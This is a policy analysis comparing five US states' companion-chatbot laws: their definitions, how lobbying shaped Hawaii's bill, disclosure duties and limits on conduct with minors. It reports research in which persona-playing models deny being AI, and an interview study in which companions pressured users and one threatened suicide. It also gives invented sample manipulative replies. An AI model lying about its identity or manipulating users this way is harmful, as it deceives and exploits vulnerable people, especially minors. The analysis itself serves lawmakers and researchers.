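Washington's exemptions depend more on how a product behaves than on what the company calls it. A customer service bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user and produces replies likely to stir emotions. A voice-activated speaker loses its exemption if it does either.

The most important exemption covers features of other products, but its wording is ambiguous. Idaho exempts a feature within another application or program "that is not a conversational AI service". Those last words could describe either the feature or the surrounding product. If they describe the feature, the exemption has no effect, because the law never covered such a feature. Courts usually avoid readings that make a provision pointless, so the words most likely describe the surrounding product. On that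 reading, a chatbot inside a word processor or photo app is exempt, however human it seems. Iowa's version has the same structure, although a regulator there could argue with slightly more force that a feature built mainly for conversation does not qualify.

The same exemption may weaken Idaho's rule on video games. A chatbot in a game is exempt only if it keeps to the game and avoids mental health, self-harm and material harmful to minors. But a game character is also a feature of another program, so if it discusses suicide with a player, it loses the game exemption but may still qualify for the broader one. A court could hold that the specific rule on games prevails, since its conditions would otherwise have no effect. Iowa has no rule on games, so a game chatbot there probably stays exempt whatever it discusses with the player.

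Idaho and Iowa also exempt software that covers a "narrow and discrete topic". An algebra tutor seems to qualify. A chatbot that gives teenagers dating advice might too, although its conversations could be as intimate as those with a companion chatbot. NetChoice, a technology trade association, complained that the same phrase in a Hawaii draft offered no workable standard, in testimony for a hearing on 18 March (included in Hawaii State Department of Education, 2026). NetChoice was arguing for a narrower law, but the phrase is also a problem for regulators, who will have to decide how many subjects a tutor can teach and still be exempt.

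Another Idaho exemption covers services accessible only to people with a commercial agreement or "similar business arrangement" with the operator. Legislators probably had corporate customers in mind, since the provision also mentions enterprise contracts. But the operator of a companion app open only to paying subscribers could still argue that every subscriber has a commercial agreement with it.

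### Which companies and users the laws reach

In Idaho, Oregon and Washington, a company can be an operator just by making a chatbot available. Iowa and Hawaii cover only a person who both develops the service and offers it to the public. This may leave a gap when one company builds a finished chatbot and another sells it under its own brand, because the seller did not develop it and the builder may not offer it to the public.

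A company that builds an app on somebody else's model has still developed the service, even if OpenAI or Google trained the model. Aidgentic, an automation agency, told Hawaii's senators in February that this was unfair to small businesses, which cannot fix flaws inside a model they do not control. It compared the rule to blaming a website builder for a fault in the browser, but did not persuade the senators. Idaho, Iowa and Hawaii all protect the developer of a model from liability for a chatbot that another company builds with it, so the duties stay with the company that built the chatbot.

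Some of the laws' protections also depend on whether the user has an account. Hawaii defines a user as someone who has or creates an account or profile, and most of the duties towards minors in Idaho and Iowa concern account holders. A 13-year-old in these states who opens a chatbot in a browser without logging in may therefore lack much of a registered user's protection. Washington's definition of a user, by contrast, includes anyone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, and Oregon's law does not limit its protections for minors to account holders.

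### Seven products under the five laws

The table applies the definitions to seven products. Four of the laws do not yet bind companies, so courts have had little chance to interpret them. Several answers could change depending on a product's settings or how a judge reads the law.

| Product | Idaho and Iowa | Oregon | Hawaii | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic character on Character.AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
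| ChatGPT | Probably covered | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Gemini as a separate app | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Gemini in Google Docs | Exempt | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Probably exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Homework tutor | Exempt if the topic is narrow | Exempt if solely educational | Probably not covered | Probably exempt |
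| Talking toy that befriends a child | Unclear | Unclear | Covered, but the child may not be a "user" | Probably covered |

Character.AI is the easiest case, but in Oregon and Hawaii coverage still depends on the character. A fictional boyfriend who remembers a girl's worries and asks about them meets the whole test, while a character who only narrates a dungeon adventure might not. Oregon deals with this partly by also regulating platforms that give access to AI companions. In Hawaii, Character.AI might argue that its users develop the characters, though the company builds the system that generates what they say.

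The choice of definition could determine whether a law covers ChatGPT. Washington's test probably does, because ChatGPT can remember past conversations and discuss personal problems at length. In Oregon and Hawaii, OpenAI would have a reasonable defence, because it offers ChatGPT as an assistant and the chatbot mostly responds to what people ask. A prosecutor or plaintiff could answer with chat logs in which ChatGPT raised a user's feelings unprompted. Those logs would help to show what ChatGPT does, but both laws also require that somebody designed it to simulate a relationship. The Oregon and Hawaii laws may therefore not cover the kind of product Adam Raine used.

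Google told Hawaii's senators in February that Gemini's safeguards for users under 18 "help prevent claims of sentience or the simulation of human-like relationships". This is likely to be Google's defence. If the statement is accurate, Google did not design Gemini to simulate a relationship with minors. The argument is weaker in Washington, where it is enough that the chatbot can sustain such a relationship.

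Gemini might summarise a long document inside Google Docs, which does not resemble companionship under any of the definitions. Meta AI in WhatsApp is harder to classify. WhatsApp carries conversations between real people and does not simulate them, so Meta AI looks like a feature of a product that is not itself a conversational AI service. If so, Idaho and Iowa would exempt it, even though a teenager can talk to it much as they would to ChatGPT. The same assistant in its own app would probably be covered.

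Most of the laws do not cover an ordinary homework tutor, though for different reasons. In Idaho and Iowa, a tutor that teaches every school subject might not be narrow enough to be exempt. Oregon exempts educational software only if it operates solely for an exempt purpose, so a tutor that also offers friendship would lose the exemption. Washington's definition of an operator excludes chatbots "used specifically for educational purposes", but the clause is so loosely worded that it is unclear whether a friendly tutor would still be excluded. ChatGPT does not become an educational product because a student uses it for chemistry.

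Talking toys raise the most difficult questions. Suppose a plush bear remembers a six-year-old's fears and asks about them at bedtime. Idaho, Iowa and Oregon exempt voice-activated assistants for consumer devices, and the manufacturer might say that the bear is one. Washington's exemption would not apply, because the bear sustains a relationship. Hawaii has no exemption for devices, and the bear meets all three parts of the state's test. But if a parent registered the bear, the child has no account and may not be a "user", so Hawaii's special protections for minors might not apply. In Iowa and Hawaii, the manufacturer could also point out that it bought the chatbot from someone else.

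### Evidence of a shared draft

*Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026 by the AI policy outlet Transformer, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's. It found that the six were structurally similar to Oregon's but more lenient toward companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits and applied the extra rules for children only in narrowly defined circumstances. Transformer concluded that the similar wording of the exemptions suggested some coordination.

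The statutes and drafts support that conclusion. Hawaii's first House draft defined a conversational AI service in almost the same words as Idaho's law, including the phrase "textual, visual, or aural communications". Both states' lists of exemptions begin with tools for developers or researchers, followed by features of other products. Iowa's enacted list starts in much the same way. Oregon's definition is quite different, so its law resembles the others mainly in the duties it imposes.

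An odd phrase found in two states' bills is stronger evidence of a common source. Idaho's law requires reasonable measures against statements to minors that "simulate romantic or sexual innuendos", which makes little sense because a chatbot that produces an innuendo is not simulating one. Hawaii's bill had the same phrase in February, when the state attorney general's office quoted it and recommended deleting the passage as potentially vague. Two drafters are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Iowa's law has a tidier version, which refers to simulating "a romantic interaction or a sexual innuendo".

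Shared wording does not show who wrote it first. A company, a trade association or a legislator could have written the common draft. Legislators often copy from other states, as they did from California. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported that some groups there hoped to produce model legislation for the country. Demand for ready-made text was also high in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

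NPR's headline names Google as a drafter, and other evidence shows that the company was closely involved. Transformer reported that Google supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, described a familiar method in which lobbyists supply whole bills and then find local groups to support them.

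Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. In public testimony in Hawaii, it supported SB 3001 as a way to create a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry and said it already met many of the proposed requirements. That testimony is consistent with a sincere wish for a common standard, a preference for one that would cost Google little and burden its competitors more, or both.

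### How Hawaii's definition changed

Hawaii's records show both what companies requested and what legislators did. The bill's original definition was broad and expressly included systems integrated into another social media platform, application or program. The bill also covered guest users.

Google asked senators to remove both provisions. Its testimony is in the 10 February hearing file, which opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). As examples of integrated systems, Google cited Google Maps, which uses generative AI to help people find new places, and Gemini, which can summarise documents in Google Docs. It also argued that a company could meet the bill's requirements only for people who were logged in, not for guests.

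The Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 SD2*, the draft that the Senate sent to the House, contains neither provision. It exempts a feature of another application and counts only people with an account or profile. Google got the wording it wanted on both points, and none of the other five witnesses in the February file asked for either change. Senators may have had other reasons, including their stated wish to match other states' laws.

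On 17 March CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked a Hawaii House committee to add an exemption for bots that businesses use solely for customer service. Members amended the definition, according to the committee's report, the Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 HD1 HSCR1269 26* (2026). The new draft, the Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 HD1* (2026), contained CTIA's exemption word for word, as a later letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) shows. CTIA had probably borrowed the wording, since New York's law already contained a very similar passage. The draft also exempted text-activated assistants for consumer devices, whereas CTIA had proposed exempting only voice-activated ones.

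Advocates objected to the exemption for features. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI accountability, told the committee that Google Gemini and Meta AI would be exempt. His claim was too broad for Gemini, whose separate app would still have been covered. But the exemption would have let a company offer much the same chatbot in two places and follow the law in only one.

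A second House committee deleted the exemptions later in March. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the youth advocacy group Young People's Alliance, said his organisation had secured that change and limits on manipulative design. He had also told legislators that technology lobbyists had probably written SB 3001, citing identical text in other states. He preferred HB 1782, which separately defined systems "designed, marketed, or optimized" for ongoing social or emotional interaction. That definition would have allowed a regulator to rely on a company's advertising even if its engineers denied designing a companion.

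Companies quickly asked for the exemptions back. The file for the 1 April hearing, which opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), includes such requests from Google, CTIA, CCIA and Charter, the state's largest broadband provider. CCIA warned that the bill could cover customer service bots, language apps and AI tutors. It also wanted the bill to protect only children under 13, so that older teenagers would keep full access to information. That change would have excluded 13- to 17-year-olds from a bill prompted largely by harm to that age group.

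Legislators settled the dispute by replacing the definition. The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that negotiators deleted "conversational artificial intelligence service" and inserted "AI companion". They did not restore the exemptions, so Google formally lost, but the final law probably leaves out the separate Gemini app, which the version with exemptions would have covered. Advocates also gained, because a companion inside a social media app now falls under Hawaii's law if it meets the three-part test.

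Sponsors said little publicly to defend the exemptions. The lawmakers Transformer contacted did not respond, and the House committee listed its amended definition without giving a reason. Companies made the fullest arguments for the exemptions. CTIA said that customer service bots posed no material risk and that legislators should focus on systems children might realistically use for troubling conversations. Charter argued that exempting customer service bots would not weaken protection for minors.

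These arguments justify exempting a bot that handles broadband bills, but not every chatbot built into another product. Google Maps can suggest a restaurant without forming a relationship with the user, but a social media app can host a romantic character, and Idaho's law treats the two alike. Washington's approach of withdrawing some exemptions when a bot sustains a relationship would have addressed the companies' reasonable concerns while leaving a much smaller loophole.

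### The advocates' model bills

Advocacy groups wrote their own model legislation, with far broader definitions. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) define a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". They wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and Fairplay, which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. About 70 organisations and individuals, including the Young People's Alliance, endorsed the January edition. Winters and colleagues issued another edition in June.

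The bill has no exemptions for particular products and protects adults as well as children. It would cover all seven products in the table above, provided they simulate conversation. Its duties fall on anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot or otherwise makes one available, which avoids the gap between builder and seller in the Iowa and Hawaii bills. A provider would have to tell users at the start, every hour and whenever they asked that they were talking to a chatbot. It would also have to assess the risks every month, and would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care.

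Winters and colleagues try to limit companion-like behaviour mainly by restricting how providers use data. A provider generally could not use outside personal data to shape replies, build a personality profile beyond what a user's request required, or use chats to target advertisements. It could not train models on minors' conversations. These rules would make a chatbot less able to exploit a user's weaknesses, but they might not stop it from remembering what a lonely teenager typed last week, because the restriction on personal data does not cover information the user gave the chatbot.

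The *Safe AI for Kids Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, focuses on minors. It would cover conversational systems offered to the general public or to "any audience reasonably expected to include minors". A talking toy would clearly qualify. The bill applies to operators and developers, including companies that train or substantially modify the underlying model, so Aidgentic would at least share responsibility with the model's maker.

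Its central requirement is a safety evaluation before release. A state agency would assign an independent evaluator, who would test the chatbot for harms to mental health and physical safety, misuse of data, unsuitable design and financial exploitation. Testers would pose as minors and hold long conversations, since a chatbot's safeguards may fail only after many exchanges. The chatbot would need a new evaluation at least once a year and after any substantive change to its model or safety filters. Companies update their chatbots often, so a state would need to define "substantive" clearly to avoid almost continuous evaluations.

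None of the five enacted laws adopted either definition. A broad definition avoids arguments over whether a chatbot asked an emotional question unprompted, but it covers thousands of ordinary business tools. Under the bill by Winters and colleagues, a plumber whose website has a conversational booking bot would have to give users hourly notices and do a monthly risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute bill would require the same bot to pass a state-run evaluation because it is open to the general public.

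## What must a chatbot disclose, and do reminders work?

All five laws require operators to tell at least some users that a chatbot is AI and not a person, and they require more when the user is a minor. Washington requires a notice every hour while a minor is chatting. In Idaho and Iowa, a notice that stays on the screen is enough. Experiments suggest that people like and trust a chatbot somewhat less when it describes itself as AI, but none of these experiments shows that repeated reminders weaken teenagers' attachment to a chatbot or reduce the time they spend chatting.

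### Notices to users in general

In Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Oregon, an operator must give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human. One confused user who thinks the chatbot is human does not trigger this duty.

This trigger may miss the products that worried legislators. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, point out that such a duty may no longer apply once it is obvious that a companion is artificial. Someone who has just typed in a character's name and personality on Character.AI can hardly mistake it for a person.

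Washington's bill originally had the same trigger, but legislators removed it. The final text requires a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours thereafter, whether or not anyone would be misled. After the House passed the bill, the state Senate kept these intervals but narrowed the exemption for education. In the final act, the exemption covers only curriculum-aligned tools that offer no open-ended companionship.

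For its general notice, Iowa's bill lets an operator choose between a permanent label and a disclaimer "after every three hours of continuous interaction". The second option requires no notice at the start, so an adult who mistakes the chatbot for a person and logs off after two hours might never learn the truth, even though the company has complied.

### Notices to minors

Operators must tell minors that a chatbot is AI, even if nobody would mistake it for a person. The duty depends on what the operator knows about the user's age, and in Washington it also applies to any chatbot directed to minors.

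| State | Notice to users in general | Notice to minors | Break reminder for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Every user, at the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour | None |
| Hawaii | Only if a reasonable person would be misled; no set times | Permanent label, or notices at the start of each session and every hour | Part of the hourly notice, so not required with a permanent label |
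| Idaho | Same trigger as Hawaii; no set times | Permanent label, or notices at the start of each session and every three hours | None |
| Iowa | Same trigger; permanent label or a notice every three hours | Permanent label, or notices at the start and every three hours | None |
| Oregon | Same trigger; no set times | A disclosure with no set time, then a reminder every three hours | Every three hours |

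Suppose a 15-year-old logs in at four o'clock and chats without pause until half past seven, and the company knows her age. In Washington the company must send her four notices, at four, five, six and seven. Hawaii requires the same four, and the last three must also tell her to take a break, unless the company displays a permanent label instead. In Idaho and Iowa the company can use a permanent label or send notices at four and seven. Oregon requires a disclosure, most naturally at four, and a reminder at seven that she should take a break and that she is talking to software.

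Hawaii's break reminder is therefore optional in practice, because a company can avoid the hourly reminder by putting a permanent label on the screen. Oregon does not offer this alternative. Washington requires no break reminder and does not list a permanent label as an option. An operator there could argue that a label is present at the start and at every hour, but this would be risky because the act calls for a notification at stated times.

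The three-hour rules may rarely matter, because a pause could restart the count. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's law does not define a "continuing" interaction or say how long a pause must be to reset it. The rules for minors in Washington, Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa have the same problem with the word "continuous". If the girl stops for 20 minutes at half past six to eat dinner, a company in Idaho could treat the rest of the evening as a new session and show her another opening notice but no three-hour one. Oregon counts "every three hours of interaction" without requiring it to be continuous, so a plaintiff there could argue that several short chats count together toward the three hours.

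A company that wants one design for minors in all five states can show a notice at the start and an hourly notice that also suggests a break. Gluck expects some operators to give everyone hourly notices so they don't have to run different timers for adults and minors.

A permanent label does not interrupt users, but research cited in *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) shows that people stop noticing such labels. The paper reproduces the labels that Character.AI and Claude displayed in January 2026, both in small type, and suggests that the unobtrusive design may be deliberate, preserving immersion while technically satisfying the rules. Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa all require the label to be clear and conspicuous, so a regulator could object to tiny grey letters. A talking toy without a screen cannot display a label and would have to speak its notices.

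### Stopping a chatbot from claiming to be human

All five states also require reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from contradicting its disclosure, but the scope of the duty varies. Washington's covers all users. The operator must try to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing anything else that conflicts with the disclosure.

Idaho and Oregon protect only minors, and their test is whether a statement would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. Iowa uses the same test without expressly limiting it to minors. Hawaii's rule is the narrowest, because it applies only while a user is seeking or receiving help for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Oregon adds a duty to prevent material misrepresentations to minors about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data, including when the minor asks directly.

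Oregon, Idaho and Iowa also seek to prevent claims to be "sentient", while Washington and Hawaii do not mention them. A companion chatbot that tells a minor it is a machine but has real feelings for him has not claimed to be human, though Washington's separate rules on manipulation may still apply.

This duty is harder to meet than the duty to show a label. Ordinary program code displays a label every time, but a language model generates each reply from its training, the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, and no company can check every possible reply in advance. On a companion platform, the instructions usually tell the model to play a character. A user who asks for a pirate captain or a boyfriend called Jake wants the model to stay in character, which it can't do while saying "I'm an AI."

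Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how often AI models disclose that they are AI when told to play a character. They asked six models about their identity in 20 wordings, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. When told to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time. Telling the model never to break character lowered the rate further. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of text replies.

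These figures overstate how often a model would break the law. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, but a character who laughs off the question has not necessarily claimed to be human. Some replies were plain lies, though, including one from "Marcus", who claimed to be "just a regular guy". The researchers also tested single questions in English on older models such as GPT-4o.

The problem extends beyond fictional characters. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when told to act as a professional such as a neurosurgeon or financial adviser. The models were asked where their expertise came from, but not directly whether they were AI, so most of these failures were omissions, which Washington's rule on false claims may not cover.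 The same model's disclosure rate also varied greatly between professions, so an operator who tests one character cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

Adding an instruction to disclose is not a reliable fix. When Gausen and her co-authors put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before instructions to hide it, disclosure stayed below 25%. They recommend training models to be honest about being AI whatever persona they are given, or adding a filter that recognises the question and replaces a false answer. A small company that rents its model from OpenAI or Google may be unable to retrain it, so a filter is probably its best option.

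They also propose a way to keep role-play: a chatbot could answer a question about its role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", in character, but would have to answer truthfully when asked if it is human. This would work well for most conversations, but it fits the laws less well when the claim to be human is part of a story. If a teenager is playing a vampire hunter and the chatbot, as a frightened villager, says "I'm only human", nobody is deceived, yet Washington's law has no exception for fiction. In Oregon, Idaho and Iowa, an operator could argue that no reasonable person would be misled, although all three laws list explicit claims to be human as examples of misleading statements.

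The words "reasonable measures" in the final text should give a company a good defence if it tests its characters and filters direct questions, even if a character occasionally claims to be human. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, lacked those words and said that the operator "must prohibit and prevent" such claims, so a single one could have been a violation.

### Experiments on trust and attachment

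Legislators hoped that users who remember a companion is software would be less likely to depend on it. In the most relevant experiment with teenagers, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student who was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. The other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI does not have feelings.

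| Adolescents' average rating, out of 5 | Caring chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Among adolescents who gave a definite answer, 67% preferred the caring chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents were twice as likely as their children to choose the transparent chatbot, but more than half of parents still preferred the caring one. Kim and colleagues conclude that transparency reduces closeness without making the chatbot seem less helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The claim about helpfulness is weakly supported, since the gap in average helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust.

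The adolescents who preferred the caring chatbot were more anxious on average than those who preferred the transparent one, scoring 51 compared with 45 on a scale where the average child scores 50. Their parents also rated their family relationships lower. So the teenagers whom reminders are supposed to protect are the ones who least want a chatbot that sounds like a machine.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the notices in the bills. The two chatbots differed in their overall style of speaking, so the statement about feelings may have contributed little to the result. The adolescents also read someone else's conversation and never formed their own relationship with a chatbot. If anything, the findings support changing how a chatbot talks more than adding a notice to a conversation in which it still says it cares.

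Studies that separate disclosure from tone find smaller or more limited effects. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 641 people judged the empathy of texts by humans and by a language model. The researchers randomly gave the texts a human, AI or neutral label. Human-written texts scored 3.46 for emotional empathy with a human label and 3.31 with an AI label. The model's texts scored higher than the human ones for motivational empathy, whatever the label. The content of the texts seems to have affected the scores more than who people thought had written them.

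*CompanionSim* (2026) found that when a companion chatbot described itself as AI, people liked it less and had less cognitive trust in it, meaning confidence in its competence. The study does not list affective (emotional) trust among the reductions. The distinction matters because a teenager can doubt a companion's facts and still feel that it is the only one who understands them.

The theory behind reminders also assumes that chatbots influence people because they seem human-like. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested that link by assigning people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who saw Replika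 as more human-like reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, which gives the theory some support. The trial did not randomly vary how human-like Replika seemed, so people who were already more open to its influence may have been more likely to see it as human-like.

Four weeks after the same trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is a reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive.

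None of these studies gave users a notice every hour and measured whether they stopped sooner. *Safety Nudges* (2026) came closer, with a field test of a tool that displays warnings about possible risks while people use ChatGPT or Claude. Participants saw the warnings for about a week, which was too short to tell whether they would keep paying attention once the novelty wore off. The researchers recommend limiting redundant warnings and managing repetition, but a fixed hourly notice repeats the same message each time.

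Companies could largely determine how well reminders work by randomly showing some teenage users hourly notices and others a permanent label, then comparing how long they chat and how they feel. The ethical objection to assigning a distressed teenager to an AI companion would be weaker for this experiment because the participants already use one and would all receive some disclosure.

### The argument that reminders may do harm

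On 18 February 2026, while several of the bills were before state legislatures, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper arguing that mandatory reminders may not help and could do harm. They say that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are not talking to a human and become attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and that confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminders intended to reduce attachment could therefore increase it.

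They also worry that telling isolated people their only source of comfort is not a person may make them feel more alone. Campos-Castillo warned that, in extreme cases, a reminder might encourage thoughts of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their final message. The message is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

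Other research supports the first part of the argument better than the second. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning that reminders could cause distress is an inference from research on how people feel about companions, and they do not report a trial in which reminders had that effect. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

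Advocates of disclosure reply that children are different. In answers to questions from US senators, Balkam (2025), who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, wrote that children are "quick to anthropomorphize many things in their lives", or attribute human qualities to them. He saw a real benefit in warning children that a chatbot does not think as they do, and called disclosure "the bare minimum". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, considers warning labels mostly ineffective in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It agrees that children should learn that AI does not experience emotions, but would rather they learn this through education.

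Balkam's reply is convincing for a nine-year-old who may not be sure whether a character is real, but less so for a 16-year-old who has used companions for a year. It also does not show that a fourth notice in one evening adds anything to the first. The notices in the five laws cover less than Balkam and ITIF want children to know. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI, but not that its replies may be inaccurate or that it has no feelings. Frei and Sparzynski prefer a North Carolina proposal that would require companions to explain that they are statistical models and do not experience emotions such as love.

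The objection applies less to break reminders, because they do not depend on correcting a false belief. A teenager who knows she is talking to software may still have lost track of time. A reminder could help her notice, though she can easily dismiss it.

The critics and the advocates disagree most sharply about timing. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment forms. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm in those conversations, and want research on when to pause them. None of the five laws lets an operator postpone a notice to avoid such harm. In Washington, the hourly notice would be due even while a 15-year-old was telling the chatbot she wanted to die. A company in Hawaii, Idaho or Iowa could avoid that interruption with a permanent label.

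## What must a chatbot not do with a minor?

All five laws restrict sexual content for minors, but they agree on little else. Hawaii's law still allows a companion chatbot to play the boyfriend of a 15-year-old. Washington's has no rule on points or prizes, and Idaho's and Iowa's don't expressly forbid a chatbot from pleading with a child who wants to log off. The new laws still go further than California's, which lacks their broader limits on manipulative techniques, as Morgan Lewis notes.

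| Limit | Hawaii | Idaho | Iowa | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual suggestions | Urging sexual conduct; sexual comments about the user's body | Urging sexual conduct; objectifying the user; innuendo | Same as Idaho | Urging sexual conduct; innuendo | Any explicit content or suggestive dialogue |
| Romance | No rule | "Romantic innuendos"; adult–minor role-play | Romantic interaction; adult–minor role-play | Romantic interest; adult–minor role-play | Mimicking a partner or building romantic bonds |
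| Simulated emotional dependence | No rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly when the user wants to leave |
| Unpredictable rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and predictable ones too | No rule |
| Discouraging the user from leaving | Yes, in any form | No separate rule | No separate rule | Distress, guilt or sympathy | Distress or guilt; discouraging breaks |

### Sexual content, romance and simulated need

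The sexual content rules in Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa don't cover all written material. Hawaii's rule would allow a chatbot to write an explicit story for a 15-year-old as long as it didn't urge her to do anything or comment on her body. Washington's phrase "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue" would cover both the story and a picture.

Idaho, Iowa and Oregon restrict romance indirectly. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) lists romantic innuendo and simulated dependence as examples of statements that could make a chatbot pass for human. The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* and Oregon's act have the same structure. An operator could argue that "I can't stop thinking about you" is lawful if the chatbot always displays an "AI" label, because nobody would think it was human. A court would probably reject this argument,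 since it would make the examples almost redundant, but Washington avoids it by banning romantic bonds outright.

Hawaii's legislators considered a rule on romance and dropped it. A House draft (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) restricted claims that a chatbot could have a romantic or sexual relationship with a minor, as well as "simulated exclusivity" and pressure to keep chatting. In the conference report (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), negotiators deleted the definitions of "romantic relationship", "sexual relationship" and "emotional dependency". The final law covers AI companions but lets them act as romantic partners to minors if they follow its limits on sexual content and on discouraging users from leaving.

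Simulated dependence means that the chatbot appears to need the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions claimed to need care, coaxed users to keep talking and sometimes started sexual exchanges that the user did not want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample was small and recruited largely through online forums, so the study cannot show how common this behaviour is, but it shows that the behaviour these laws describe occurs in real products.

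### Washington's eight techniques

Gluck calls Washington's law the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws, partly because of its rules on engagement design. Operators must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The act lists eight such techniques, which the invented replies below illustrate.

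| Technique | Would probably breach the rule | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come back tonight and I'll make you feel better." | "Your French exercises are saved." |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "You're the most special person I've ever talked to." | "This paragraph is clearer than your first draft." |
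| Mimicking a romantic partner or building romantic bonds | "I love being your boyfriend." | "I can't be your boyfriend, but we can talk about your crush." |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | "You're going? I'll be so lonely." | "Good night. Sleep well." |
| Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | "Your friends will never get you like I do." | "Is there a friend you could tell?" |
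| Encouraging the minor to keep things from trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom about this." | "Do you want help planning what to say to your mom?" |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often | "Don't stop now, we're so close." | "This is a good place to stop." |
| Seeking gifts or purchases as necessary to the relationship | "Buy me a rose so I know you still care." | "Longer replies are part of the paid plan." |

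The list is not exhaustive, because the word "including" comes before it. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, asked legislators to add first-person language to it, arguing that "I" and "me" constantly imply that the chatbot is a person (Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). He also wanted the list to protect adults, but legislators made neither change.

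Some of these techniques could be easier for a plaintiff to prove than others. A chat log can show a chatbot telling a girl to hide something from her mother, but without a company's internal documents, it is much harder to prove that somebody designed a compliment to foster attachment. In February the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to such vague terms in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. The Washington State Legislature softened a flat prohibition in the original bill to a duty to take reasonable measures, as it did with claims to be human.

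### Why unpredictable rewards are singled out

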